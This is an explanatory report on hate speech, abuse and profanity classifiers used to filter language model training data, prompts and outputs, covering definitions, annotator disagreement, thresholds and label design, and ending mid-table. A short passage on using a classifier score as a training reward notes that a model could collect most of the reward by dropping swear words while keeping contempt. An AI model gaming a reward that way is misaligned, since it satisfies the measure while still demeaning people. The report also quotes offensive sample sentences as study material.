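# Detecting hate speech and profanity to filter language model training data and outputs

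## What these filters are and where they act

Hate speech and profanity filters are programs that find hateful, abusive or obscene sentences in large amounts of text. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to check both the text a model learns from and the text it produces. Most filters look for some mixture of hate speech, abusive language and profanity. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Abusive language is meant to insult, threaten or demean a person or group, for any reason. Profanity covers swear words and obscene expressions, whether or not they target anyone. IBM calls all three HAP (hate, abuse and profanity), while many researchers prefer the term "toxicity", which covers rude, disrespectful or harmful language.

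### How a model picks up offensive text

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the tokens that did come next. Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities, was trained on 15 trillion tokens this way (*Apertus*, 2025). Only the web supplies that much text. The procedure rewards only accurate prediction, so if an insult often follows the name of a group on web pages, a model that predicts web pages well will give that insult a high probability in the same place.

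*Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) gives an example of a language model completing an inoffensive prompt with an insult. The model, RoBERTa, fills gaps in sentences, and Liu, Ott and colleagues built it by retraining Google's BERT more carefully (*RoBERTa*, 2019). Given "I don't know that Persian people are that" with a gap at the end, it ranked "stupid" first. This is one hand-picked sentence, though, and Tillmann and colleagues do not report what RoBERTa puts in the gap for other groups. Some of the effect may come from the phrasing, which invites an unflattering adjective whoever the subject is.

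Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already measured the problem at scale in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, gave the first half of each to five models and generated 25 continuations of each opening. They scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that Google is now shutting down. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because the sample deliberately contained far more toxic sentences than the web does, and many of the harmless openings came from toxic sentences. The researchers also scored training text and found that 2.1% of documents were toxic in OpenWebText, a web corpus used to train RoBERTa, and 4.3% in the corpus used to train GPT-2.

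Later models produce toxic text less often on ordinary prompts. For *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), researchers ran 1,000 of the Gehman prompts through two newer models, 100 times each. Only 0.6% of OLMo's responses were toxic, but one prompt still produced toxic text from LLaMA in 27 of 100 runs. Harder prompts produce toxic text more often. In the stress test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which used a set of machine-written statements about minority groups called ToxiGen, four small models from 2024 gave toxic replies between 34% and 40% of the time. Polite text can also contain stereotypes. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reported that Israeli researchers had found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to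 associate them with warmth.

Part of the improvement comes from post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a current version in which the model first imitates example conversations, then practises on problems with checkable answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse replies. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models such as Mistral 7B Instruct were less toxic after this kind of training than before it, though toxic prompts still produced toxic replies. Pretraining and post-training overlap in practice. Xu and colleagues mixed about 3 billion tokens of conversation-style data into the last stretch of pretraining, so a developer who screens only the web part of the corpus would miss some of the training data.

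### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. Someone chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every text that scores at or above it. Tillmann and colleagues chose four sentences to illustrate this, which IBM's detector scored as follows.

| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
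| Those people are very nice indeed. | 0.0003 | passes | passes |
| Those people are very bad indeed. | 0.3588 | passes | flagged |
| Those people are shamelessly bad indeed. | 0.6120 | flagged | flagged |
| Those people are f*cking bad indeed. | 0.9836 | flagged | flagged |

The second and third sentences express contempt without a swear word. A blocklist would flag neither, because it flags a text only if it contains a listed word. The classifier distinguishes them from the friendly sentence and, at a threshold of 0.3, flags both. It is less clear whether it should, because its only input is the sentence, and "Those people are very bad indeed" could fairly describe a gang of kidnappers.

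The scores measure how likely a sentence is to be inappropriate, not how severe it is. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, the documentation for its commercial AI platform, defines the score as the likelihood that inappropriate content is present. Perspective API's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, has a similar definition, in which a comment with a score of 0.8 is one that 8 out of 10 people would perceive as toxic. Tillmann and colleagues present the sentences as "increasingly toxic", which comes close to treating the scores as a measure of severity. But a score of 0.9836 means that the classifier is close to certain about the fourth sentence, not that the sentence is much crueller than the third. A politely worded threat could well score lower than a friendly remark that contains a swear word.

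Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Google's machine-learning course defines the two standard measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category.
- Recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags.

Harmless texts that the classifier flags are false positives, and they lower precision. Suppose 10,000 sentences include 200 abusive ones, about the proportion of toxic documents in OpenWebText, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 180 sentences, of which 140 are abusive. Precision is 140/180, or 78%, and recall is 140/200, or 70%. Suppose that with the threshold lowered to 0.3, the classifier flags 400 sentences, of which 180 are abusive. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 45% and false positives increase from 40 to 220. In a corpus of a billion sentences with the same mix, the lower threshold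 would flag 22 million harmless sentences. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate.

IBM tells its customers that a low threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.2, is "safer" and a high one "more risky", while warning that safe content may trigger the filter at the low end. Those terms describe only the risk of letting offensive text through, since a low threshold increases the risk of removing a harmless writer's text.

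### Where a filter can act

A developer can use the same classifier at five points in a model's lifecycle, and what happens to flagged text differs at each.

- Pretraining data. In the procedure that Tillmann and colleagues describe, the developer scores every sentence and discards a document if too large a share of its sentences reaches the threshold. The Apertus team ranked web documents in nine languages by toxicity score and dropped the top 5% in each language. That fixes how much text goes and lets the cut-off score vary from language to language.
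- Post-training data. Offensive text can enter a model during fine-tuning too, as Jonker and Gomstyn, in *Purifying AI*, an IBM explainer, point out. Deleting it is not always the aim here. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and in the comparison runs for *IF-GUIDE* (2025) the training pairs included toxic text on purpose, so that the model would learn to avoid it.
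- The reward used in training. In reinforcement learning a model generates answers, and the procedure makes high-reward answers more probable. Tillmann and colleagues propose using the "non-HAP" score, one minus the classifier's score, as the reward. No text is removed at this point; the classifier's judgement goes into the model itself, mistakes included. "Those people are very bad indeed" would earn a reward of 0.64, against 0.02 for the version with the swear word, so a model could collect most of the reward by giving up swearing and keeping the contempt.
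- The user's prompt. On IBM's platform, a flagged prompt never reaches the model, and the user gets a message that the input was rejected. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also sits at this point, but it supplies only a score, and each application sets its own threshold and decides what to do. Its developers do not count sensitive vocabulary alone as evidence of harm.
- The model's output. IBM's platform replaces flagged output with a notice that it has removed potentially harmful text. A developer can also step in earlier, while the model is still choosing its words, and favour continuations with low scores.

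Speed matters at all five points, which is why IBM (2024) released a very small detector, with 38 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for both live checking and scoring documents in bulk. The consequences of a mistake depend on where the filter acts. When a filter wrongly blocks a prompt or a reply, the user sees the notice and can complain or rephrase. But if a document is wrongly dropped from the pretraining data, its author will probably never know, no later filter can restore it, and the loss carries over into every product built on the model.

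### From blocklists to guard models

BERT's developers had no filter for harmful content in 2018 and relied on respectable sources, Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports. As developers began training on the open web, they adopted blocklists. The best-known case is C4, a web corpus that Google filtered with a public list of obscene words. Word lists miss a good deal of toxic text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word-based test flagged 0.01% of documents in the cleaned C4 as toxic, while a trained classifier flagged 5.75%, though the second figure includes every document with even one flagged sentence. Developers next turned to small trained classifiers, such as the profanity-check program for a corpus called The Pile and a fastText model (a fast, simple text classifier)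 for another called Dolma. The newest kind of filter is the guard model, a separate language model that checks prompts or outputs against a list of forbidden content. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. Some developers still use the older methods. For *Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM's team screened training documents by counting words from a keyword dictionary. It is hard to say how common each method is today, because Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports tend to describe their filtering in a sentence or two, or not at all.

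More capable classifiers still disagree on what to flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models of about eight billion parameters each over some 300,000 web sentences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge, but only 0.30 between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard. The models disagree partly because they have different lists of harms to look for, and Llama Guard's list follows Meta's usage policy.

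A filter for hate speech or profanity raises four questions. The first is what exactly it detects. The second is whether an attack on a religion, an insult to a stranger and a stray swear word are similar enough for a single score to capture. The third is how well the classifiers detect their targets, and whose harmless sentences they flag. The fourth is how removing the flagged text affects the people who wrote it or appear in it, and the model trained on what remains.

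## What hate speech, abuse, profanity and toxicity mean

A classifier learns its categories from annotators, people who read example sentences and label each one. The filter then looks for whatever they understood by "hate speech" or "toxic". The published definitions are short and sound alike, but they variously depend on the target of a sentence, the speaker's intent, the effect on readers, or just the words used, so the same sentence can be hate speech by one definition and harmless by another.

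### What each definition turns on

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their identity, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. This description depends on the target, so it can apply even if the speaker feels no hatred and intends no harm. The UN excludes speech about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. By that rule, "their scripture is nonsense" is not hate speech, but "people who believe that scripture are vermin" is.

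The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to member governments, covers expressions that denigrate people for such characteristics or "incite, promote, spread or justify violence, hatred or discrimination" against them. The authorities consider intent only when they judge how severe a case is, along with the political context, the speaker's status and the audience.

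IBM's definition of hate speech includes intent. Jonker and Gomstyn write that hate speech consists of expressions of hatred based on attributes such as race or disability, and "shows an intent to hurt, humiliate or insult the members of a group". Tillmann and colleagues quote two more definitions from other researchers in their paper's appendix. One adds political conviction to the protected characteristics, so contempt for socialists or conservatives would count. The other counts an attack on an individual as hate speech only if the attacker targeted the person for belonging to a group.

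Many philosophers doubt that hate speech has a single correct definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who lists four ways to define it: by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it uses, or its connection to dignity. The slogan "Arabs out of France" contains no slur, so a definition based on words misses it. One based on ideas catches it, but may also catch "Only French nationals should occupy France", which conveys roughly the same idea less harshly. Post thinks any definition must be justified by the results it achieves. On that view, a definition for filtering training data need not match one for prosecuting a speaker. Philosophers also disagree about whether hate speech requires hate. Teresa Marques, in *Does hate speech express hate?*, argues that it does, but concedes that this view is now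 unpopular.

Jonker and Gomstyn define abusive language as rude or hurtful language "meant to bully, debase or demean someone or something". This definition requires intent but allows any person or thing as the target, so it could cover a harsh review of a printer.

They define profanity as "toxic words such as expletives, insults or sexually explicit language". Including insults is odd, since "idiot" is an insult but not really a swear word. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a commercial moderation service, defines profanity more narrowly as "obscene or vulgar language".

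Some definitions of toxicity depend partly on how readers react. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the conversation, though researchers dispute this effect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the published definition requires both rudeness and the effect on readers, while the annotation scheme accepted either. Google's announcement of the service, *When computers learn to swear*, also joined the two criteria with "or". Google Cloud's definition omits the effect on readers and covers any content that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable".

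Perspective also returns separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and "identity attacks", which are the closest to hate speech. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, never explained how these relate to toxicity. Their review of 241 papers found that some had research questions about hate speech but measured toxicity, without mentioning the difference. This approach would count a rude remark about a referee as hate speech.

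### Two questions about abuse

In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted that some messages one research team labelled as hate speech were only derogatory or offensive under two other teams' guidelines. They proposed sorting abuse by whether it targets a specific person or entity or a whole category of people, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. The examples below come from their paper, except the call for killing, which is a paraphrase.

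| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at someone in particular | "You're a sad little f*ck" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| Generalised to a group | A call to kill all the gay people in a city | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Cyberbullying belongs in the top row because it always has a victim. Hate speech can fall into any of the four cells. A racial slur aimed at a named user is directed, while a claim about an entire ethnic group is generalised. Waseem and colleagues call language "explicit" when it is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive. Such language does not have to include a swear word, and their explicit examples include a message without profanity that tells someone to kill themselves.

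Implicit hate is hate speech that contains no slur or swear word and relies on stereotype, irony or coded terms. The coded terms can be arbitrary. Some forum users wrote "skypes" for Jews and "Google" for African Americans, and a blocklist containing these words would also flag many technology articles.

Political language can be harder to label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "Food stamp programs help many inner-city families", which some listeners hear as a remark about Black Americans. The philosopher Justin Khoo argues that "inner city" has no hidden racial meaning, and that listeners make the racial inference themselves if they already believe that poor African Americans live in inner cities. If Khoo is right, an annotator cannot find the prejudice by reading only the sentence, because the prejudice depends on the audience.

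Profanity does not fit on either axis, because both classify abuse and a profane text may not be abusive. For example, one of the posts that Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used in *Annotators with Attitudes* complains about mosquito bites that "f*cking hurt". The post has no target, so it is neither directed nor generalised, and it contains no abuse, so the swear word does not make it explicit abuse. Sap and colleagues therefore treat vulgarity as a separate property, and they distinguish vulgar words that refer to an identity, such as slurs, from those that do not. Profanity and hate speech overlap most in slurs, though slurs are not always hostile.

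### Seven hard cases

The table applies the definitions to seven invented sentences. "Disputed" means that the answer changes with the definition or with the reader.

| Case | Hate speech | Abusive language | Profanity | Toxicity | What the disputed answers depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing in delight: "I f*cking love my family" | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Whether rudeness alone is enough |
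| Polite claim of inferiority: "With respect, people from that country are born less intelligent" | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | The speaker's intent; who is reading |
| Insult unrelated to any group: "You useless idiot" | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Whether profanity includes insults |
| Reclaimed slur between friends: "Happy birthday, my favourite [slur]" | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed | Whether the word or its use matters; who is reading |
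| Counterspeech: "Nobody should call my neighbours [slur]" | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed | Whether quoting a word counts as using it |
| Dictionary entry: "[slur]: an offensive term for a migrant" | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Whether quoting a word counts as using it |
| Threat with no rude word: "I know which school your daughter goes to" | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Whether an effect on the reader is enough |

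Swearing out of delight is the clearest case of profanity without abuse. It should not be toxic under Perspective's published definition, because few people would leave a discussion over someone's affection for their family. But annotators who find swearing rude could label it toxic under the looser rule they were given. Google evidently knew of the problem, because its model descriptions present a separate "severe toxicity" score as less sensitive to positive uses of swear words. The documentation of the *perspective package* for the programming language R reproduces these descriptions.

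Some definitions would miss the polite claim of inferiority. It demeans people for their nationality, so it is hate speech under the United Nations and Council of Europe definitions. But a sincere pseudo-scientist might write it without feeling hatred or intending insult, and it would then fall outside IBM's definitions of both hate speech and abuse. A definition based on rude words would miss it too, yet readers seem to take offence without such words. The posts that Sap and colleagues collected include "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" and four similar ones, none with a swear word. White annotators rated the five an average of 3.59 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and Black annotators rated them 3.85.

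Calling someone a "useless idiot" is abuse because the speaker intends to insult them. If the target is Muslim or gay, it becomes hate speech only if the speaker is attacking them for that. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to assume a motive.

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a counterexample to definitions of hate speech based on the words used, since it would be odd to call a friendly greeting hate speech because it contains a slur. Whether the greeting is friendly depends on who is speaking to whom, so identical text from a hostile stranger could be an attack.

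Counterspeech answers or condemns hate speech, often by quoting it. The Council of Europe lists exposing, criticising and condemning hate speech among the ways to combat it, which suggests that quoting a slur to condemn it is not itself an offence. Philosophers of language disagree about whether quotation makes a slur harmless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore hold that slurs are prohibited words and that the prohibition covers mentions as well as uses. Elisabeth Camp replies that a speaker can sometimes confine the offence to the person quoted. On Anderson and Lepore's view, even a dictionary entry for a slur breaks a taboo. That may be a reason to mask the word, but not to call the lexicographer hateful, because the entry attacks nobody and includes a warning that the term is offensive.

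Whether the polite threat counts as toxic may depend on whether the definition uses "and" or "or". A parent who received it would very likely leave the discussion, which is enough under the looser "or" rule. But the sentence is not rude, and "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" don't quite fit it either. The threat would also be hate speech under the United Nations definition if the sender had chosen the family for its religion, which the text does not reveal.

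A yes-or-no label fits such cases poorly. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, a book on the disputes over the term, distinguishes paradigmatic hate speech, grey-area hate speech and speech that is not hate speech. IBM's detector has only two classes, so the annotators must put every grey-area case in one of them.

### Why annotators disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators' beliefs. In their main study, Sap and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism: five with swear words, five in African American English and five with anti-Black content. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including their views on politics, free speech and racism. The researchers then measured the correlation between each attitude and the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1.

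Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (−0.57), which was the strongest link. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm found the posts more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist (−0.44). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, so beliefs mattered more than race here. Conservative and traditionalist annotators, however, rated the vulgar posts as more toxic. A team could therefore be strict about swear words and lenient about prejudice, or the reverse, depending on whom the developer hired.

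The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, and 85% of its participants were white. Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary annotation work, with 571 posts and six annotators for each. The effects were in the same direction, though several that had been clear in the first study were no longer significant. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale.

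What people consider toxic also depends on their experience. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

The instructions can matter even more. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) gave the same 200 posts to three groups of 20 annotators and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

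- Annotators whom the researchers asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached a kappa of 0.20.
- Annotators who had to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition to go by, reached only 0.15.
- Annotators who answered that same question with detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

The short definition did not improve agreement, and annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who relied on personal feeling. This casts doubt on whether the one-sentence definitions quoted above would help annotators agree. But the study was only a small illustration, and earlier evidence on guidelines was mixed. Waseem and colleagues cite one study in which detailed guidelines did not make non-experts more reliable, and they recommend annotators with specialist knowledge for implicit abuse.

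They also expect more agreement when abuse has an identifiable victim, and cite 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying against kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because percentage agreement, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance. If two annotators each flagged 10% of posts, they would agree on 82% of all posts by chance, so 93% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.61, near the bottom of that range.

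### Is disagreement error or information?

There are practical reasons to treat disagreement between annotators as error. A filter has to keep or drop each sentence, and a classifier cannot learn a clear boundary from contradictory labels. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing datasets serve to train classifiers and should therefore ideally follow a prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply a fixed rule and set their own views aside. It adds that nearly everyone agrees on many messages. Few developers would want an annotator's racist beliefs to influence whether a post is labelled racist.

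The argument for treating annotator disagreement as information is that the usual practice of averaging a few ratings into one label hides who disagreed. If two targets of a remark find it hateful and four bystanders do not, the majority label is "harmless", which leaves no record of the targets' view. Sap and colleagues recommend looking beyond such aggregated labels and recording who gave which rating. A descriptive approach, which asks annotators for their own judgement, keeps the variation. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) bases the choice of approach on the purpose, and recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation, with rules that draw on local hate speech law. Filtering a corpus is similar to moderation in this respect, although no single local law covers a corpus drawn from the whole web.

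Whether to combine annotators' differing judgements into a single label probably depends on which notion they are labelling. Perspective defines toxicity partly by its effect on readers. If a remark would drive one annotator out of a discussion but not another, both can be right, and a single label hides one of their judgements. The UN defines hate speech by the text and its target, so two annotators who apply that definition to the same sentence and reach opposite answers cannot both be right, though the sentence alone may not be enough to tell which one is.

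Labels made under detailed guidelines still reflect the personal beliefs of whoever wrote the guidelines. A kappa of 0.78 means that 20 people applied one rule fairly consistently, and they could have been just as consistent in applying a rule that every reclaimed slur is hate speech.

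## Should hate, abuse and profanity share one label?

Tillmann and colleagues built IBM's detector as "a single classifier" for hate, abuse and profanity, so its score does not show which of the three a sentence contains. A developer could instead give each category its own label. The choice affects what annotators have to decide, what the classifier learns, and what the developer can do with a flagged sentence.

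### The argument for one label

A developer could defend the single label with five premises:

- Businesses want hate, abuse and profanity kept out of their products.
- The three often occur in the same sentence.
- Annotators cannot reliably tell them apart.
- Hate speech is rare, so pooling it with the rest gives the classifier more positive examples to learn from.
- One small model costs less to run than three.

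If all of this is true, separate labels add work without any benefit, because the filter will remove the sentence anyway. Tillmann and colleagues appeal directly to the business premise, describing hateful, abusive or profane output as "not suitable for business use".

Before deciding which labels to merge, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tested which ones annotators confuse. They planned to label 80,000 tweets, and took five labels for bad behaviour from earlier research: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. Annotators read a definition of each label and could choose several per tweet. Five people judged each of 300 tweets in a first round, and 10 to 20 people then judged each of the 88 tweets that had been marked as inappropriate.

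The researchers then measured whether tweets that drew many votes for one label also drew many for another. In the second round, "offensive" and "abusive" had a statistically significant correlation of 0.32. "Hateful" had no significant correlation with any other label, with values from −0.08 to 0.13. The researchers merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one label, "abusive", and kept "hateful" separate. They dropped "cyberbullying" because annotators seldom chose it, and because bullying usually involves repetition, which nobody can see in a single tweet. When annotators judged the 300 tweets again with the shorter list, at least four out of five agreed on almost 70% of them. The researchers acknowledge that this was partly because the task had become simpler.

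This is good evidence for merging some labels, but weaker evidence that hate is distinct. Eighty-eight tweets are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Founta and colleagues report that annotators often chose "hateful" together with other labels. On another measure of similarity, "abusive" and "hateful" were the second-closest pair. They kept hate as a separate label partly because of its definition, which names the groups that hate speech targets.

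Their merged category also contains more than abuse. The definition of "abusive" given to annotators included rude language with profanity that merely shows "intense emotion", so swearing that isn't aimed at anyone would qualify. The study therefore supports merging abuse with profanity, but not merging either with hate. IBM's team later translated part of the same dataset to train detectors for languages without labelled data, such as Japanese. They used only the labels HAP and non-HAP, which removed the distinction between hate and abuse that the original researchers had decided to keep.

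### The argument for separate labels

Hate, abuse and profanity do different kinds of harm. Hate speech demeans everyone in a group, including people who took no part in the conversation. An insult targets one person, and a swear word may hurt nobody.

Hate, abuse and profanity also call for different responses. A customer who types "why won't this f*cking printer work" needs help with a printer, and a rejection notice would only make things worse. A threat may need quick human review. The law can also treat hate speech separately. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, point out that the European Union's code of conduct for platforms requires them to review illegal hate speech within 24 hours. A moderator with one queue for all three categories would have to find those cases among messages that only contain swearing. A developer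 filtering training data might want to keep a novel whose characters swear but discard a racist pamphlet that contains no swearing.

A merged score also cannot be split back into its categories. If a sentence scores 0.98, no threshold will show whether the reason was a slur or an expletive. Hartmann and colleagues cite a similar problem with Perspective's toxicity score. Other researchers compared it with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A developer can run a different classifier later, which requires another pass through the corpus, but only if they have kept the flagged text.

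### What happened when researchers tried to separate them

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started with Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used such terms and randomly sampled about 25,000 of those users' tweets containing at least one term. At least three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers told the labellers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful.

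Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority label, 5% were hate speech, 76% were only offensive and about 17% were neither. A merged label would have covered four-fifths of the tweets, about 94% of which were not hate speech. The researchers mainly object that merging treats many ordinary people as hate speakers, including African Americans using everyday slang and fans quoting rap lyrics.

Davidson and colleagues' classifier, a simple statistical model based mostly on words and short phrases, did well overall, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 90%. For hate speech, precision was 44% and recall 61%. Precision was low largely because the dataset had far more offensive tweets than hateful ones. The classifier wrongly marked about 5% of some 18,850 offensive tweets as hateful. That is about 940 tweets, more than the roughly 760 hateful tweets it found. The researchers trained the final model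 on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets, so it might do worse on new ones.

Most of the classifier's errors on hate speech were tweets it rated as less hateful than the annotators had. One tweet claimed that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States, and the classifier marked it as harmless, probably because the tweet contains no slur.

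The annotators tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive. A developer who used these biased labels to remove only hate speech would leave much of the misogyny in the corpus. Separating the categories makes this choice visible, but someone still has to decide which language counts as hateful and which as merely offensive.

Malmasi and Zampieri likewise found, in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (2017), that the main difficulty was telling hate speech and profanity apart. In *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018), they tried harder to separate the two, using 14,509 tweets that Davidson's team had labelled, of which 2,399 were hateful, 4,836 offensive and 7,274 neither. They trained 16 classifiers on different features, such as sequences of four letters or pairs of words, and then trained another to combine the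 results. The combined classifier got 79.8% of held-out tweets right, against 50.1% for always guessing "neither". It correctly identified 96% of the tweets that were neither and 77% of the offensive ones, but only 36% of the hateful ones, which it often classified as merely offensive.

The best argument for merging comes from the same results that look like strong evidence against it. Mistaking hate for offensive language does no damage if the filter deletes both. Of the tweets that the classifier called harmless, 9% were hateful or offensive, which is about 690 of the 7,235 tweets in those two categories. A filter that removed everything the classifier marked as either hateful or offensive would therefore have had a recall of about 90% for the two together. Even if all 690 missed tweets had been hateful, it would have caught 71% of the hate speech, about twice as much as the "hate" label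 caught alone. However, the classifier used three labels, so this result supports filtering both categories together but not necessarily merging their labels.

Malmasi and Zampieri reviewed the classifier's apparent errors by hand and found many cases where the classifier was right and the annotators were wrong. Other errors occurred because the classifier had no understanding of meaning. For example, it labelled the threat "Girls like you need to be 6 feet under" as harmless. Both teams used methods that match words and letters, whereas a current language model would very likely recognise that idiom. The recall figures from 2017 and 2018 are therefore a poor guide to how well today's models can separate hate from profanity. The mislabelled tweets are a more lasting problem, because a better model trained on them would still learn from wrong labels.

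### Do the premises hold?

Most businesses probably want hate, abuse and profanity kept out of a customer-service chatbot's replies, but they may not want all three kept out of everything else. Malmasi and Zampieri doubt that anyone should filter every text with offensive language, given how common swearing is in informal conversation. Where a business does want all three treated the same way, a developer can do that without giving them a shared label.

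Much hate speech contains offensive words, but most offensive language is not hate speech. Profanity was among the strongest signals for both the hateful and the offensive class in Malmasi and Zampieri's data, and Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 86% of the tweets labelled racist were given that label because they contained offensive words. Every tweet in Davidson and colleagues' own sample contained a term from a list of supposed hate speech, yet only 5% were hateful. The sample can't be used to estimate how much hate speech contains no listed term, because the researchers never collected those tweets.

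Annotators have trouble telling hate speech from offensive language. In the Davidson data, all annotators agreed on about 70% of the tweets labeled "offensive", but on only about a quarter of those labeled "hate speech". Merging the labels would remove some of this disagreement, since two people who disagree over whether a slur is hateful or just offensive would both choose HAP. It would not help when they disagree over whether a sentence is harmless, as they may with a reclaimed slur.

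Hate speech is rare. Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label. Merging the labels produces more positive examples, but few of the additional ones are hateful. In the Davidson data, merging would have increased the positives from about 1,240 to about 20,000, and a classifier could get most of those right by learning a list of swear words. Vidgen and Derczynski, who reviewed 63 datasets, warn that a classifier may learn a category badly if it has too few examples or if the category contains very different things. They call it an open question whether detailed labels help. A direct test would train the same model on the same sentences with merged and with separate labels, and compare how much hate speech each version found. Davidson's team and Malmasi and Zampieri trained only three-way classifiers, so neither study made this comparison.

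Founta's team supplemented a random sample of 70,000 tweets with 10,000 that had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. This gave them far more hateful and abusive tweets than random sampling alone would have, but the method cannot find politely worded hate.

Another option is to combine existing datasets, but their labels often do not match. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared six public datasets and concluded that most were incompatible because their creators defined equivalent concepts differently. In one, "aggression" was a kind of hate speech against women or immigrants, while in another it could be any hostile remark, including a sarcastic one. Merging everything into a single label would make the files fit together, but a rude joke could still be a positive example in one dataset and a negative example in another.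 Separate labels have the same problem, because "hate speech" also meant different things in different datasets.

Separate labels for hate, abuse and profanity would barely slow a detector down. Running three models would be expensive, but a single model can return all three scores after reading a sentence once. In IBM's small English detector, each extra label would add 577 parameters to the existing 38 million, because the final layer needs one weight for each of the 576 numbers that represent the sentence, plus a constant. That detector takes about 9 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, against 64 for one built on the standard BERT model. Tillmann and colleagues attribute the speed to its smaller size, with four layers instead of twelve. The main expense of adding labels is paying for annotation.

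### How a good recall figure can hide missed hate

Merging the three labels also makes a detector harder to evaluate. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sentences with hate, abuse or profanity. Each sentence counts once, as hate if it is hateful, as abuse if it is abusive but not hateful, and otherwise as profanity.

| Category | Sentences | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 800 | 784 | 98% |
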